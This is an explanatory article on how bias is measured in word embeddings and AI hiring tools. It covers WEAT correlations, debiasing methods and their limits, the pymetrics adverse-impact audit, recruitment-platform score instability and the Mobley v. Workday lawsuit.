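Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained word2vec and fastText vectors, scored them with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) and built them into two kinds of software. The first kind does coreference resolution, which includes working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", "he" is the physician. They measured how much better the software did on sentences like this than on versions with "she", which go against the stereotype. The second kind detects hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. They compared its performance on tweets aimed at different groups, such as men and women.

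To calculate a correlation, the researchers needed embeddings with many levels of bias, so they made some vectors less stereotyped and others more so. One way was to delete sentences from the training text. Deleting sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" lowers the bias, while deleting ones like "He was a talented housekeeper" raises it. The other way was to change finished vectors, moving "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst", or the reverse. After each change, they measured both the vectors and the software again.

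"Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias" reports no correlation between scores on WEAT, a test of bias in embeddings, and bias in the systems using them that held across tasks, languages and types of embedding. With word2vec, higher WEAT scores went with somewhat more stereotyped errors about pronouns, but with fastText they did not. In English hate speech detection, the WEAT score and the gap in recall between groups rose together when the researchers changed the bias by adjusting trained vectors, but moved in opposite directions when they deleted sentences from the training text.

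Even the unaltered vectors gave conflicting results. The detector built on fastText was 10 points more precise on hate speech aimed at men than on hate speech aimed at women. The one built on word2vec was 4 points less precise on hate speech aimed at men, although both embeddings were trained on the same tweets.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the word lists were partly to blame. The WEAT lists compared career with family, or mathematics and science with the arts, while the pronoun test used jobs such as physician and secretary. Katô and Miyao repeated the comparison with 45 embeddings and also ran WEAT with words taken from the product tests. The table gives the correlations for word2vec between the WEAT score and the gap in F1, which combines precision and recall.

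| Product test | Standard WEAT lists | Matched lists |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, meaning is the only clue | 0.06 to 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Pronouns, grammar also helps | −0.14 to −0.09 | 0.91 |
| Hate speech, tweets aimed at men and women | −0.12 to −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Hate speech, white and African American English | −0.05 to −0.03 | −0.04 |

The component score correlated strongly with stereotyped pronoun errors when it was computed with matched lists, and fastText gave similar figures. The score showed no correlation with the standard lists, and even the moderate correlation that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had found for word2vec disappeared.

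Matching the lists helped little with hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so the detector's decision depends on much more than the listed words. In the pronoun test, the software mainly has to link "he" or "she" to a job, which is nearly what WEAT measures.

The high correlations also come from favourable conditions, because the researchers varied the bias by moving the same occupation words that both tests then measured. Their results show that the score can follow a deliberate change to known words, but they do not show that it can rank embeddings from different makers.

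A high correlation also does not mean that the embedding's and the product's bias scores reach zero together. Among the word2vec embeddings, a WEAT score of 0 corresponded to a gap of about 0.1 in F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in favour of stereotyped sentences. Katô and Miyao therefore warn developers not to replace the product test with WEAT.

### Bias before and after fine-tuning

Many newer systems start from a pretrained language model, which developers fine-tune by training it further on examples of one task. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether bias passes from the pretrained model to the fine-tuned one. They fine-tuned a transformer called RoBERTa to recognise people's occupations from the online biographies collected for *Bias in Bios*, with the pronouns removed, and separately to recognise toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion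 pages.

For the pretrained model, the researchers measured how strongly it associated "she" or "he" with an occupation in sentences such as "she is a nurse". For the finished classifier, they divided the share of women in an occupation whom it correctly identified as working in it by the same share for men. Across the 28 occupations, the correlation between the two measures was 0.43. In the toxicity task, the correlation across 50 terms for groups of people, such as "gay" and "Muslim", was 0.59.

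Steed and colleagues found that changing the pretrained model hardly changed the occupation classifier, although on these figures alone a component test looks like a moderately good predictor. They subtracted a gender component from the model's vectors at strengths of up to 50 times the standard setting. At every strength, the finished classifier was about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon who was male as one who was female. They also replaced the pretrained weights with random numbers. After fine-tuning, the biases for the 28 occupations still correlated at 0.93 with those of the ordinary model.

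Most of the bias came from the biographies used for fine-tuning. In a statistical comparison of all the versions, reducing the pretrained bias by as much as the correction achieved for nurses was associated with a 0.5% rise in the ratio between women's and men's recognition rates. A 10% rise in the prevalence of women's biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in that ratio. The pretraining text and the biographies reflect the same society, in which most nurses are women, so their biases can be correlated without one causing the other.

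Pretraining still mattered in the toxicity task. Deleting every fine-tuning comment that mentioned a group reduced the bias only in models without pretraining. A pretrained model could classify the single word "gay" as toxic, and Steed and colleagues suspect it learned this from insults on the web. When they balanced the numbers of men and women in each occupation in the data, the pretrained model's biases stayed almost the same.

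### Why the two scores come apart

Halving a component's bias score can leave the product just as biased, because training on a particular task determines how much each number in a vector counts. Suppose a résumé classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. On a gender coordinate, women's résumés average 0.1 and men's −0.1. If training on past hiring decisions gives this coordinate a weight of −3, women score 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 lower than men on average. If a developer then halves the coordinate, to 0.05 and −0.05, the component's bias score also halves. But retraining the classifier on the same decisions can double the weight to −6, which restores the gap of 0.6.

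The weight can also be close to zero. Gender is of little use in separating refund requests from complaints about late deliveries, so biased vectors may do no harm in software that does this. The product's own data can create a bias that the vectors never had, as in the classifier that started from random numbers.

How far these findings apply depends on how much training follows. Steed and colleagues fine-tuned on about 400,000 biographies, which could change the whole model. A hiring tool that simply ranks résumés by cosine similarity has no later training, so a bias in the vectors affects its scores directly. Even then, the effect on an applicant depends on the wording of the advertisement, the cut-off and the other applicants, and a component test measures none of these.

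### Subtracting the gender direction

The correction that Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed in 2016 first requires deciding which words may keep their gender. Using dictionary definitions, they picked 218 words, such as "sister", from the 26,377 in their reduced vocabulary. They then trained a classifier to extend the list to the full file of 3 million entries, which produced 6,449 gendered words. The method treats all other words as neutral.

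Every neutral word has a vector w of length 1, and g is the gender direction, also of length 1. The new vector is

w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

The top line subtracts the component of w that lies along the gender direction. The division stretches what remains back to length 1.

In an invented embedding with three coordinates, the first coordinate represents gender, so the gender direction g is (1, 0, 0). The other two represent differences in how people use the words.

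| Word | Vector before | Gender component | Vector after |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.60, 0.64, 0.48) | 0.60 | (0, 0.80, 0.60) |
| receptionist | (0.60, 0.48, 0.64) | 0.60 | (0, 0.60, 0.80) |
| captain | (−0.60, 0.64, −0.48) | −0.60 | (0, 0.80, −0.60) |

For "nurse", the subtraction leaves (0, 0.64, 0.48), which has a length of 0.8. Dividing by 0.8 gives (0, 0.80, 0.60).

A second step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only in gender. This makes "babysit", which had been much closer to "grandmother", equally close to both. The step also removes useful differences, since people can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" one. Bolukbasi and colleagues offered a softer version that preserves more of these differences, but it removed fewer stereotypes.

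The full correction reduces the direct bias of neutral words to zero by construction. It also had some effect on indirect bias. Among the five occupations closest to the softball end of the line from football to softball, "infielder" and "major leaguer" replaced "receptionist" and "waitress", though "bookkeeper" stayed. Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote that applications could use the new vectors "without amplifying gender bias". They had tested the vectors on analogies and word similarity, but not in an application.

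### What the correction leaves behind

In the invented example, no word has a gender component after the correction, yet the words remain grouped by gender. The cosine similarity of "nurse" and "receptionist" falls only from 0.97 to 0.96. The similarity of "nurse" and "captain" rises from −0.18 to 0.28, which is still low.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for the same effect in real vectors: the corrected Google News vectors and the gender-confined variant of GloVe, without its gender coordinate. They took the 500 neutral words that leaned most female before the correction and the 500 that leaned most male. A program then sorted the 1,000 words into two clusters without information about gender. In a second test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and had it guess the original leaning of 4,000 others. Random guessing would be right half the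 time in either test.

| Test | Google News, original | Google News, corrected | GloVe, standard | GloVe, gender confined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier guesses gender | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

The groupings survive the correction because gender contributes very little to most similarities. For two vectors of length 1, the gender direction adds the product of their gender components to the dot product. The average size of this component for occupations in the Google News vectors was 0.08, so gender adds only 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064, to the similarity of two typical occupations. For two much more gendered words, with components of 0.3 each, removing the gender direction would still lower the similarity by only 0.09. After the correction, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist",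 "caregiver" and "teacher".

Gonen and Goldberg consider the similarity among words associated with women more dangerous than those words' link with "she". A résumé classifier trained on biased decisions could learn to mark down résumés containing some of these words, then do the same for words with similar embeddings. They did not build such a classifier.

Their percentages probably overstate how much stereotyping remains. The most gendered words included "bra" and "breastfeeding" on the female side and "rookie" and "training_camp" on the male side. Many such words belong together because they share a subject, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had deliberately kept links among fashion words and among football words. This objection applies less to the results for professions. The more a profession had originally leaned male, the more male-leaning neighbours it had, and the correction reduced this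 correlation only from 0.747 to 0.606.

### How a lower score can mislead the next audit

An auditor who compares "nurse" with "she" and "he" in the corrected file gets two identical scores, and the same is true of every other neutral word. The test can no longer detect bias, because the correction works by setting the difference between those scores to zero.

Suppose a firm measures the direct bias of its components and looks more closely at those that score above 0.05. It would examine the original Google News vectors, which score 0.08, and might also find the link between "receptionist" and "softball". It would skip the corrected vectors, which score 0, even though they keep most of the groupings by gender. If a product uses the corrected vectors in a way that disadvantages women, the result is a latent harm, one that a component in use can cause but that none of the tests applied to it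 would show.

Product tests can have a similar problem. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) describes fine-tuned models that scored well on product tests after a correction, although software could still easily extract gender from their internal vectors. Retraining only the last layer could bring the bias back. An adopter who retrains that layer on new data could therefore restore a bias that the maker's tests no longer detected.

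A correction that improves the component score can even make the product worse. In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) tested Bolukbasi's own 2016 method in a working classifier, using the *Bias in Bios* occupations. The table shows the classifier's accuracy, the average gap between men and women in the share of people whose occupation it recognised, and how often a second classifier could guess a person's gender from the first one's internal vectors.

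| Version | Accuracy | Gap, in points | Gender guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GloVe | 81.8% | 9.1 | 86% |
| Gendered words deleted from the biographies | 80.4% | 7.0 | 68% |
| Standard correction | 80.7% | 11.9 | 88% |
| Correction of every word | 81.7% | 6.9 | 66% |

The standard correction increased the gap by almost a third. It does not change words such as "she" and "he", which reveal a person's gender. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and in uncorrected vectors their small gender components vary enough to obscure that signal. In a 20-word biography with one "she", whose gender component is 0.6, the average is 0.03 if the other 19 words have no gender component. With "he" it would be −0.03. In uncorrected vectors, the other 19 words could easily shift the average by more than that. The correction removed this noise and made gender easier for the classifier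 to use.

### Corrections that reduced errors

Prost and colleagues then applied the correction to every word, so that "she" and "he" had the same vector. This reduced the gap from 9.1 to 6.9 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, a better result than deleting gendered words from the text. This is good evidence that changing the vectors can make a classifier fairer. However, about three quarters of the gap remained, and the method would not suit a translation system, which has to distinguish "she" from "he".

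Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, reduced bias much more in coreference resolution. Their system used ELMo, an early model whose word vectors depend on the surrounding sentence. On sentences where only the meaning showed who the pronoun referred to, it scored 79.1 when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and 49.5 when it did not, a gap of 29.6 points.

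Two remedies reduced the gap. The first reduced it to 11.1 points without changing the trained system. It made a gender-swapped copy of each test sentence and gave the system the average of the two sets of vectors. The second reduced the gap to 1.0 point by adding a gender-swapped copy of the training text and retraining the system. Each remedy lowered the score on an ordinary coreference benchmark from 72.7 to about 71.

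The second remedy closed the gap partly by making the system worse at stereotyped sentences, where its score fell from 79.1 to 65.9. Its score on the other sentences rose from 49.5 to 64.9, so the average improved slightly.

The larger improvement therefore came from changing the product's training data, which fits Steed and colleagues' explanation of where the bias comes from. Their attempt to balance the data may have failed because it changed only the number of men and women. Swapping genders trains the system on both a male and a female version of each sentence, so the surrounding words no longer indicate which gender is more likely.

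Other studies support correcting the component. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) reports that changing the bias in a language model's input embeddings affected its bias in a later task. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes a method in which one team reduces a language model's bias and others then fine-tune it without further precautions. The researchers tested it on four tasks, including hate speech detection and coreference, and reported that it worked. They corrected the model by fine-tuning it, which changed much more than one direction in the vectors. Steed and colleagues consider their own findings compatible with this result.

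Summaries can make such successes look more general than they were. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) credits the debiased vectors in Escudé Font and Costa-jussà's translation experiment with a huge improvement on gender and a gain of one BLEU point, but no version that used debiased vectors achieved both.

### A 2026 audit of hiring embeddings

Text embedding models raise the same problem and add some new ways to misread a score. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) audited six models of the kind that hiring software uses to match people with jobs. Yadav works for Randstad, a staffing company, but the audit did not cover Randstad's data or production models.

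The main test used 99,000 biographies from *Bias in Bios*. For each of the 28 professions, Yadav calculated the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies and treated higher similarity as a sign of less bias. A first analysis compared two models by pooling all the pairs, up to about 290 million for one profession. The averages differed by only 0.0046, but the p-value was practically zero.

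That certainty came from counting the same people repeatedly. Pairing 17,000 men with 17,000 women produces 289 million pairs from only 34,000 biographies, so each unusual biography affects 17,000 pairs. The test treated all the pairs as independent evidence. Yadav replaced it with a comparison of the 28 professions, counting each one once.

The result for knowledge distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's output, remained very strong. Distillation reduced the average similarity for a model called E5-Base from 0.776 to 0.599, and similarity fell in all 28 professions. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of all 28 moving in the same direction would be 2 / 2²⁸, or less than one in 100 million. A different kind of fine-tuning, which trained the model to separate relevant pairs of documents from irrelevant ones, reduced the average by only 0.012, which could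 be due to chance.

Yadav then subtracted the vectors' average from each one and, in a further check, removed the strongest patterns they shared. The difference between E5-Base and its distilled version became unstable and in some cases reversed.

Re-centring matters because cosine similarity depends partly on what two vectors have in common. For example, a man's biography might be at (3, 1) and a woman's at (3, −1) in one model, and at (1, 1) and (1, −1) in another. The biographies are equally far apart in both models, but their cosine similarity is 0.8 in the first and 0 in the second, only because the coordinate they share is larger in the first. Subtracting the average of the two biographies from each one gives (0, 1) and (0, −1) in both models, with a similarity of −1.

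The fall from 0.776 to 0.599 may likewise mean that distillation made all the biographies less similar to one another. The tiny probability shows that the fall was consistent across professions, but not that gender was the reason. Comparing men's biographies with other men's would help separate the two explanations, since a general loss of similarity would show up there too.

Yadav still concludes that distillation increased bias, because a second test also suggested an increase. That test, StereoSet, compares how close a sentence is to a stereotyped completion and to one that contradicts the stereotype. For professions, the distilled E5-Base leaned towards the stereotype by 0.0129 (p = 0.0004). That p-value is low enough to be convincing even among the 24 results the audit reports. But for race, the original model had a significant lean of 0.0094 and the distilled version had none, so StereoSet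 supports Yadav's conclusion for professions but not for race.

A bias score on a component can show whether a particular file contains a particular association, for the words or texts in the test. The score is easy to obtain, and a bad one is a good reason to test the product. But a good score doesn't rule out associations that nobody tested, or show that the product treats people fairly, which also depends on later training, the adopter's data and the cut-off.

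Yadav did not measure rankings and names a ranking test as the next step. E5-Base had the highest similarity of the six models. A buyer could take that to mean it had the least bias, although Yadav warns against comparing different families of models this way. In Malt's ranking test, a larger E5 model strongly favoured the masculine versions of French profiles. The two tests used different models and languages, so the results don't contradict each other, but a buyer who saw only the similarity score would have had no warning of this preference.

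## Auditing language components already in use

To connect a bias in an embedding with harm to job applicants, an auditor needs to know what the embedding contains, which products use it, how those products score people and which applicants advance. A single organisation rarely has all of this information, and applicants have almost none of it.

### What each party can see

| Party | What it can usually see | Harms it could detect | Harms it could not detect |
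|---|---|---|---|
| Component maker | Training text and vectors | Stereotyped associations in the vectors | Unfair rankings in other companies' products |
| Tool vendor | Component and version; scores for all its customers' applicants | Gaps between groups across many employers, if it has data on race, gender or age | Discrimination by recruiters after they see the scores |
| Employer | Its own applicants, their scores and its hiring decisions | Large gaps in jobs with many applicants | Small gaps; an embedding's part in any gap; rejection of the same people elsewhere |
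| Applicant | Their own application and its outcome | Almost none | Unequal treatment, because they can't see anyone else's score |
| Outside researcher | Published vectors, trial accounts and any data a company shares | Associations in public files; score changes when only a name changes | Effects on real applicants, unless a company cooperates |

Amazon could find the bias in its experimental recruiting tool by 2015 partly because it filled several of these roles itself. Most employers buy their hiring software, and even the vendor may lack the data it needs to test for bias. The American vendor pymetrics, for example, let its customers decide whether it could ask applicants about their race and gender.

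Applicants have to guess why they were rejected. Derek Mobley, who sued the software company Workday in 2023, says that employers using its tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Some rejections came within hours, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from the radio station Dayton's BIN 1340. A quick rejection suggests that no person read the application, but it doesn't show whether the software relied on a sensible requirement or a biased score.

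Outside researchers run into obstacles even with models that are not secret. Yadav planned to include two models trained on occupational data in the 2026 audit of hiring embeddings but could not because of a software access problem.

### The pymetrics study

The best-documented case of late discovery in a working hiring tool is that of pymetrics, which had applicants play online games that measured traits such as trust, processing speed and willingness to take risks. Because the case involves no text, it is evidence about how audits miss disparities but not about word embeddings.

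For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 of the employer's current staff from that of random people in the pymetrics database. The model scored every applicant between 0 and 1, and Bommasani and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. The average position received 2,404 applications, and pymetrics recommended 58.2% of applicants. The researchers assume that employers rejected most of the others without looking further, though they had no record of the employers' final decisions.

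pymetrics had looked for bias. It tried to remove disparities from each model, and outside researchers whose work it funded inspected seven models and supported that claim. In 2023 its own researchers published selection rates for many groups and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidance.

That guidance starts with the impact ratio:

r = s / s_max

Here s is the selection rate of the group in question and s_max is the rate of the most selected group. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Because a low ratio can arise by chance when few people apply, the auditor also calculates

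z = (s_max − s) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/n_max) )

where n and n_max are the numbers of applicants in the two groups and p is the selection rate for both groups together. If the tool selected both groups at the same underlying rate, z would be beyond 1.96 in one direction or the other only about 5% of the time. A position shows adverse impact if r is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96.

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4,197,168 applications to 156 employers, made between December 2018 and December 2022. Overall, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. This was consistent with the company's published analysis. But US guidelines from 1978 apply the test to each job, so the researchers repeated it for every position with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race.

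| Measure | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact, before correction for repeated testing | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) |
| Positions with adverse impact, after correction | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to the positions in the row above | 25.9% | 14.7% |
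| Extra recommendations if those positions had matched the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The correction is needed because hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k whose p-value is no larger than 0.05 × k / m. Only the first k results count as significant, which limits the expected share of false alarms among them to 5%, or about four of the 82 positions. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a regulator deciding where to investigate might still prefer the longer list.

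Grouping positions into broad occupations still hid most of the problem. In computing and mathematics, the average impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, although eight of the 48 positions showed adverse impact after the correction. Looking at gender alone was also misleading. Only 17 positions showed adverse impact on women, but 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women.

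### How pooling hides a disparity

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, illustrates the effect with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it could look like this:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
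|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 280 of 400 (70%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.86 |
| Finance | 60 of 200 (30%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both together | 340 of 600 (57%) | 340 of 600 (57%) | 1.00 |

For the finance job, z is 4.1, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The pooled figures show no difference at all.

Pooling can hide a disparity even when the tool doesn't favour Black applicants for any job. Suppose the tool recommends 80% of both groups at the warehouse, but still recommends 30% of Black applicants and 50% of white ones at the finance firm. If 800 of 1,000 Black applicants apply to the warehouse, 800 of 1,000 white applicants apply to the finance firm, and the rest of each group apply to the other employer, the pooled rates are 70% for Black applicants and 56% for white ones. The tool then appears to favour Black applicants, although it disadvantages them at the finance firm.

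An auditor can correct for these different application patterns and still report a combined figure. For each job, the auditor calculates how many Black applicants the tool would have recommended at the job's overall rate, then adds up the differences from the actual numbers. In the example with different application patterns, the finance job's overall rate is 46%, so the expected number is 92 of 200 and the shortfall is 32. The warehouse job has no shortfall, so the combined shortfall is also 32. In the example in the table, however, the tool recommended 20 more Black applicants than expected for the warehouse job and 20 fewer for the finance job, so the total is again zero and only separate results for each job reveal the disparity.

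### Why the disparity took years to find

The test that exposed the disparity was about 40 years old when pymetrics scored the first of these applications. The researchers published their summary on 26 May 2026, more than seven years after the first applications and over three years after the last. pymetrics could have separated its results by position at any time. An employer with the race data and enough applicants could have tested its own positions, but it could not have seen that other employers had the same problem.

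Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that pymetrics used for positions at more than one company. Applicants' game results also stayed on file for 330 days, so someone rejected by one employer's model could apply to another employer that used the same model, get exactly the same score and not know why. This resembles several products loading pretrained vectors that contain the same stereotype, except that pymetrics had a record of where its models were used.

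Different models also often agreed. Of the applicants who tried four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If the four decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% of applicants would have been rejected from all four. Among applicants to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, but only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so that is about 21 people.

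The findings have other limits. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected people and positions. However, the measured rates could be too high or too low if applicants who report their race differ from those who don't. They also could not tell who would have done the jobs well, or whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well for the employers. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law.

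### Monitoring outcomes job by job

The direct remedy is for vendors and employers to calculate selection rates for each job and keep doing so. This measures what happens to real people, and it can detect harm whether the cause is an embedding, past hiring decisions or the cut-off. But it does so only after people have lost opportunities, and it doesn't identify the faulty component.

Many jobs have too few applicants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between selection rates of 40% and 50%, which is an impact ratio of exactly 0.8, at the usual 5% significance level, an employer needs about

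7.84 × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.10² ≈ 385

applicants in each group. Even pymetrics' positions were often too small. The study's figures imply an average of about 90 applications from people who reported being Black and 365 from people who reported being white. With those numbers, the chance of detecting the same gap is only about 40%. An employer that finds nothing in a job with 30 applicants has learned very little.

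Combining several years of applications for the same job helps, provided the tool has not changed. Combining different jobs creates the pooling problem again.

Monitoring also requires employers to collect sensitive information, and applicants may reasonably hesitate to tell an employer their race, age or disability. Bommasani and colleagues add that their own findings may discourage other vendors from recording demographic data or sharing it with researchers. Voluntary monitoring therefore gives an advantage to companies that don't collect this data, because neither they nor outsiders can find a racial disparity in records that omit race.

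*Recruitment rewired*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends that employers expand their monitoring for fairness and bias and inform candidates better about automated decisions. It is based on voluntary discussions with employers, not on an audit, so it probably gives a better picture of willing employers than of secretive ones.

An outcome audit, like a test of word vectors, covers only the groups its auditors choose, so a check of race and gender gives no information about age or disability. Auditors can add groups each time they repeat an audit, as people complain or researchers report new associations. But an auditor who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a fair tool has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, and correcting for that makes real gaps harder to detect. Dividing applicants by race, gender and age at once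 also leaves very few people in each group. One sensible compromise is to treat a result for a new group as a reason to collect more data, and to decide in advance which result would lead the company to change or withdraw the tool.

### Paired résumés and unstable scores

Auditors can run paired-résumé tests, such as Wilson and Caliskan's name swaps and Malt's masculine and feminine profiles, before anyone applies and without anyone's demographic data.

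Researchers have long used fictitious applicants to study employers, and critics object to the deception and question whether the results measure what researchers think they do. A vendor can avoid the deception by running the pairs through its own tool privately, but it still has to choose which cues to change. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs argue could have indicated his race. A test that changed only his first name would have left the college in both versions. The method also suits text better than other assessments. Changing the name attached to a set of reaction times does not create a useful test pair, and Bommasani and colleagues note that fictitious applicants could not easily play pymetrics' games.

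Unstable scores also make auditing difficult. The campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. Its *Humanless Resources* reports that both platforms gave different scores to the same CV for the same job. The *Technical Annex* (2026) sets out the method. Using free trial accounts, the testers created ten identical openings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. One real staff member applied to each set with the same CV, once per opening, and then ten times to a single opening.

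Talenteria lets employers set score thresholds that sort applicants automatically. The testers set it to reject applicants who scored below 6 out of 10, interview those who scored from 6 to 9 and make offers to those who scored above 9. Scores for identical applications varied enough that one could lead to an interview and another to a rejection.

The testers also had ChatGPT write a CV for each person from a list of previous jobs and the full text of the advertisement. Both platforms scored these CVs higher than the human-written ones, even though only the human-written ones named employers and universities. Talenteria (2026) denied intentionally favouring AI-written CVs and suggested that a CV tailored to an advertisement contains more matching terms. This is plausible, but it doesn't justify the higher score.

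Privacy International tested reliability and did not vary race or gender. Its evidence comes from two people, two jobs and trial accounts, and Manatal labelled its AI features as beta. Even so, the result matters for bias audits, because an auditor can't detect bias by comparing one pair of résumés if two copies of the same résumé get different scores.

Suppose identical résumés receive scores with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting an average disadvantage of 0.5 points for women. The number of runs needed for each version is about

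15.7 × 1² / 0.5² ≈ 63

With ten runs per version, the tester could reliably detect only differences of about 1.25 points or more. The tester can measure the bias by averaging many runs, but real applicants normally get one score, so the tool would still be unreliable for them even without the bias.

### Recording components and versions

Talenteria's reply also shows how quickly a test can go out of date. The company used OpenAI models from the GPT-4 generation during the trial, but by July 2026 it had moved to the GPT-5 family and changed its scoring criteria. It releases a new version about once a month. Some customers use their own OpenAI accounts and choose among the supported models, so two employers using the product on the same day could be running different models. Talenteria's models are large language models, but a test of a product built on word embeddings can also go out of date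 when the company replaces the embedding.

A component inventory would record what each product contained when it scored an applicant. For a word embedding, the entry would need its source and version, any correction, and whether the company had trained the vectors further. For a text embedding model run on another company's server, the entry would need the model's exact name and the date. The entry should also include the cut-off and any later training.

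Software companies already keep such lists, called software bills of materials, to track security flaws. CycloneDX, a common format for these lists, has covered machine-learning models since 2023. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can confirm that two products contain the same copy. But it changes completely if a single number in the file changes, so it can't identify downloaded vectors that a firm has adjusted. When a model runs on someone else's server, the user has no file to check and has to trust the provider's version label.

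Keeping these records takes staff time, and vendors may regard the inventory as a trade secret. They could give it to an auditor in confidence, but applicants and outside researchers still wouldn't see it. An inventory lets a company that learns of a flaw find the affected products and lets an auditor decide whether last year's test still applies, though it doesn't reveal any harm by itself.

### Warning adopters about copied vectors

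Firms had been able to download the Google News vectors for about three years when researchers reported stereotypes in them in 2016. The paper warned people who read research on language software, but it did not reach developers who had loaded the file once and turned to other work. There is no known list of the products that contain copies.

The Workday lawsuit shows why a list of users is useful. A judge ordered the company to identify the customers that had enabled its AI features, HR Dive reported, even though Workday argued that some of its products should not count. Workday could produce this list because customers use those features through its service. The maker of a free download has no such list. It could ask users to register for notices, but they could pass the file on to people who had not registered.

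A useful notice would identify the file and version, describe the test and word lists behind the finding, and state which uses might be affected. Makers of word vectors could imitate the public system of numbered flaw reports used in software security. But a security flaw often has a demonstration that either works or fails on a given version, whereas the harm from a biased component depends on the product that uses it. Adopters who receive a notice should therefore test their products before they replace anything.

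Replacing an embedding can also take a lot of work. Two separately trained embeddings may place words at similar distances from one another but use different coordinates. In a hypothetical two-dimensional example, a classifier scores each word by adding its coordinates, so a word at (0.6, 0.8) scores 1.4. If a new embedding rotates the whole space by 90 degrees, the word moves to (−0.8, 0.6) and its score falls to −0.2, although every cosine similarity is unchanged. The adopter therefore has to retrain everything that relied on the old coordinates, recalculate any stored résumé vectors and reset the cut-off. A corrected copy of the old file avoids most of this work, but it may retain the groupings by gender that the correction was supposed to remove.

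pymetrics had an early-warning arrangement of a sort. Its agreement with the researchers gave the company 30 days to review a paper before publication and allowed it to begin fixing problems immediately if the findings were negative. The company could ask the researchers to delete confidential information but could not block the paper. The agreement did not require anyone to notify the affected applicants, or the employers whose positions had shown adverse impact.

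### What Mobley v. Workday has settled

*Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether a vendor can be liable for the effects of its hiring tools. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed claims that its tools have discriminatory effects. She reasoned that, if the allegations are true, employers delegate part of their hiring to software that takes part in the decision. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) then let applicants aged 40 and over join a single age discrimination claim, which at that stage required only plausible allegations. In June and July 2026, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge let claims under California law continue and refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claims.

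No court has decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

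Both arguments show how missing records affect a lawsuit. Applicants can't see which features an employer had switched on, so they can't easily prove that software scored them. A log of every scored application would settle whether it did. Workday also argues that applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence, because most job applications fail, so both groups of employers would produce many rejections.

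Workday also says that its responsibility could only be judged job by job. This resembles the method that exposed the pymetrics disparity, but in court it could force thousands of applicants to sue separately over jobs with too little data. The 2025 order treated whether the system disadvantaged older applicants as a question common to all of them, despite differences between employers. A court could let applicants sue together and still require the experts to report results for each job.

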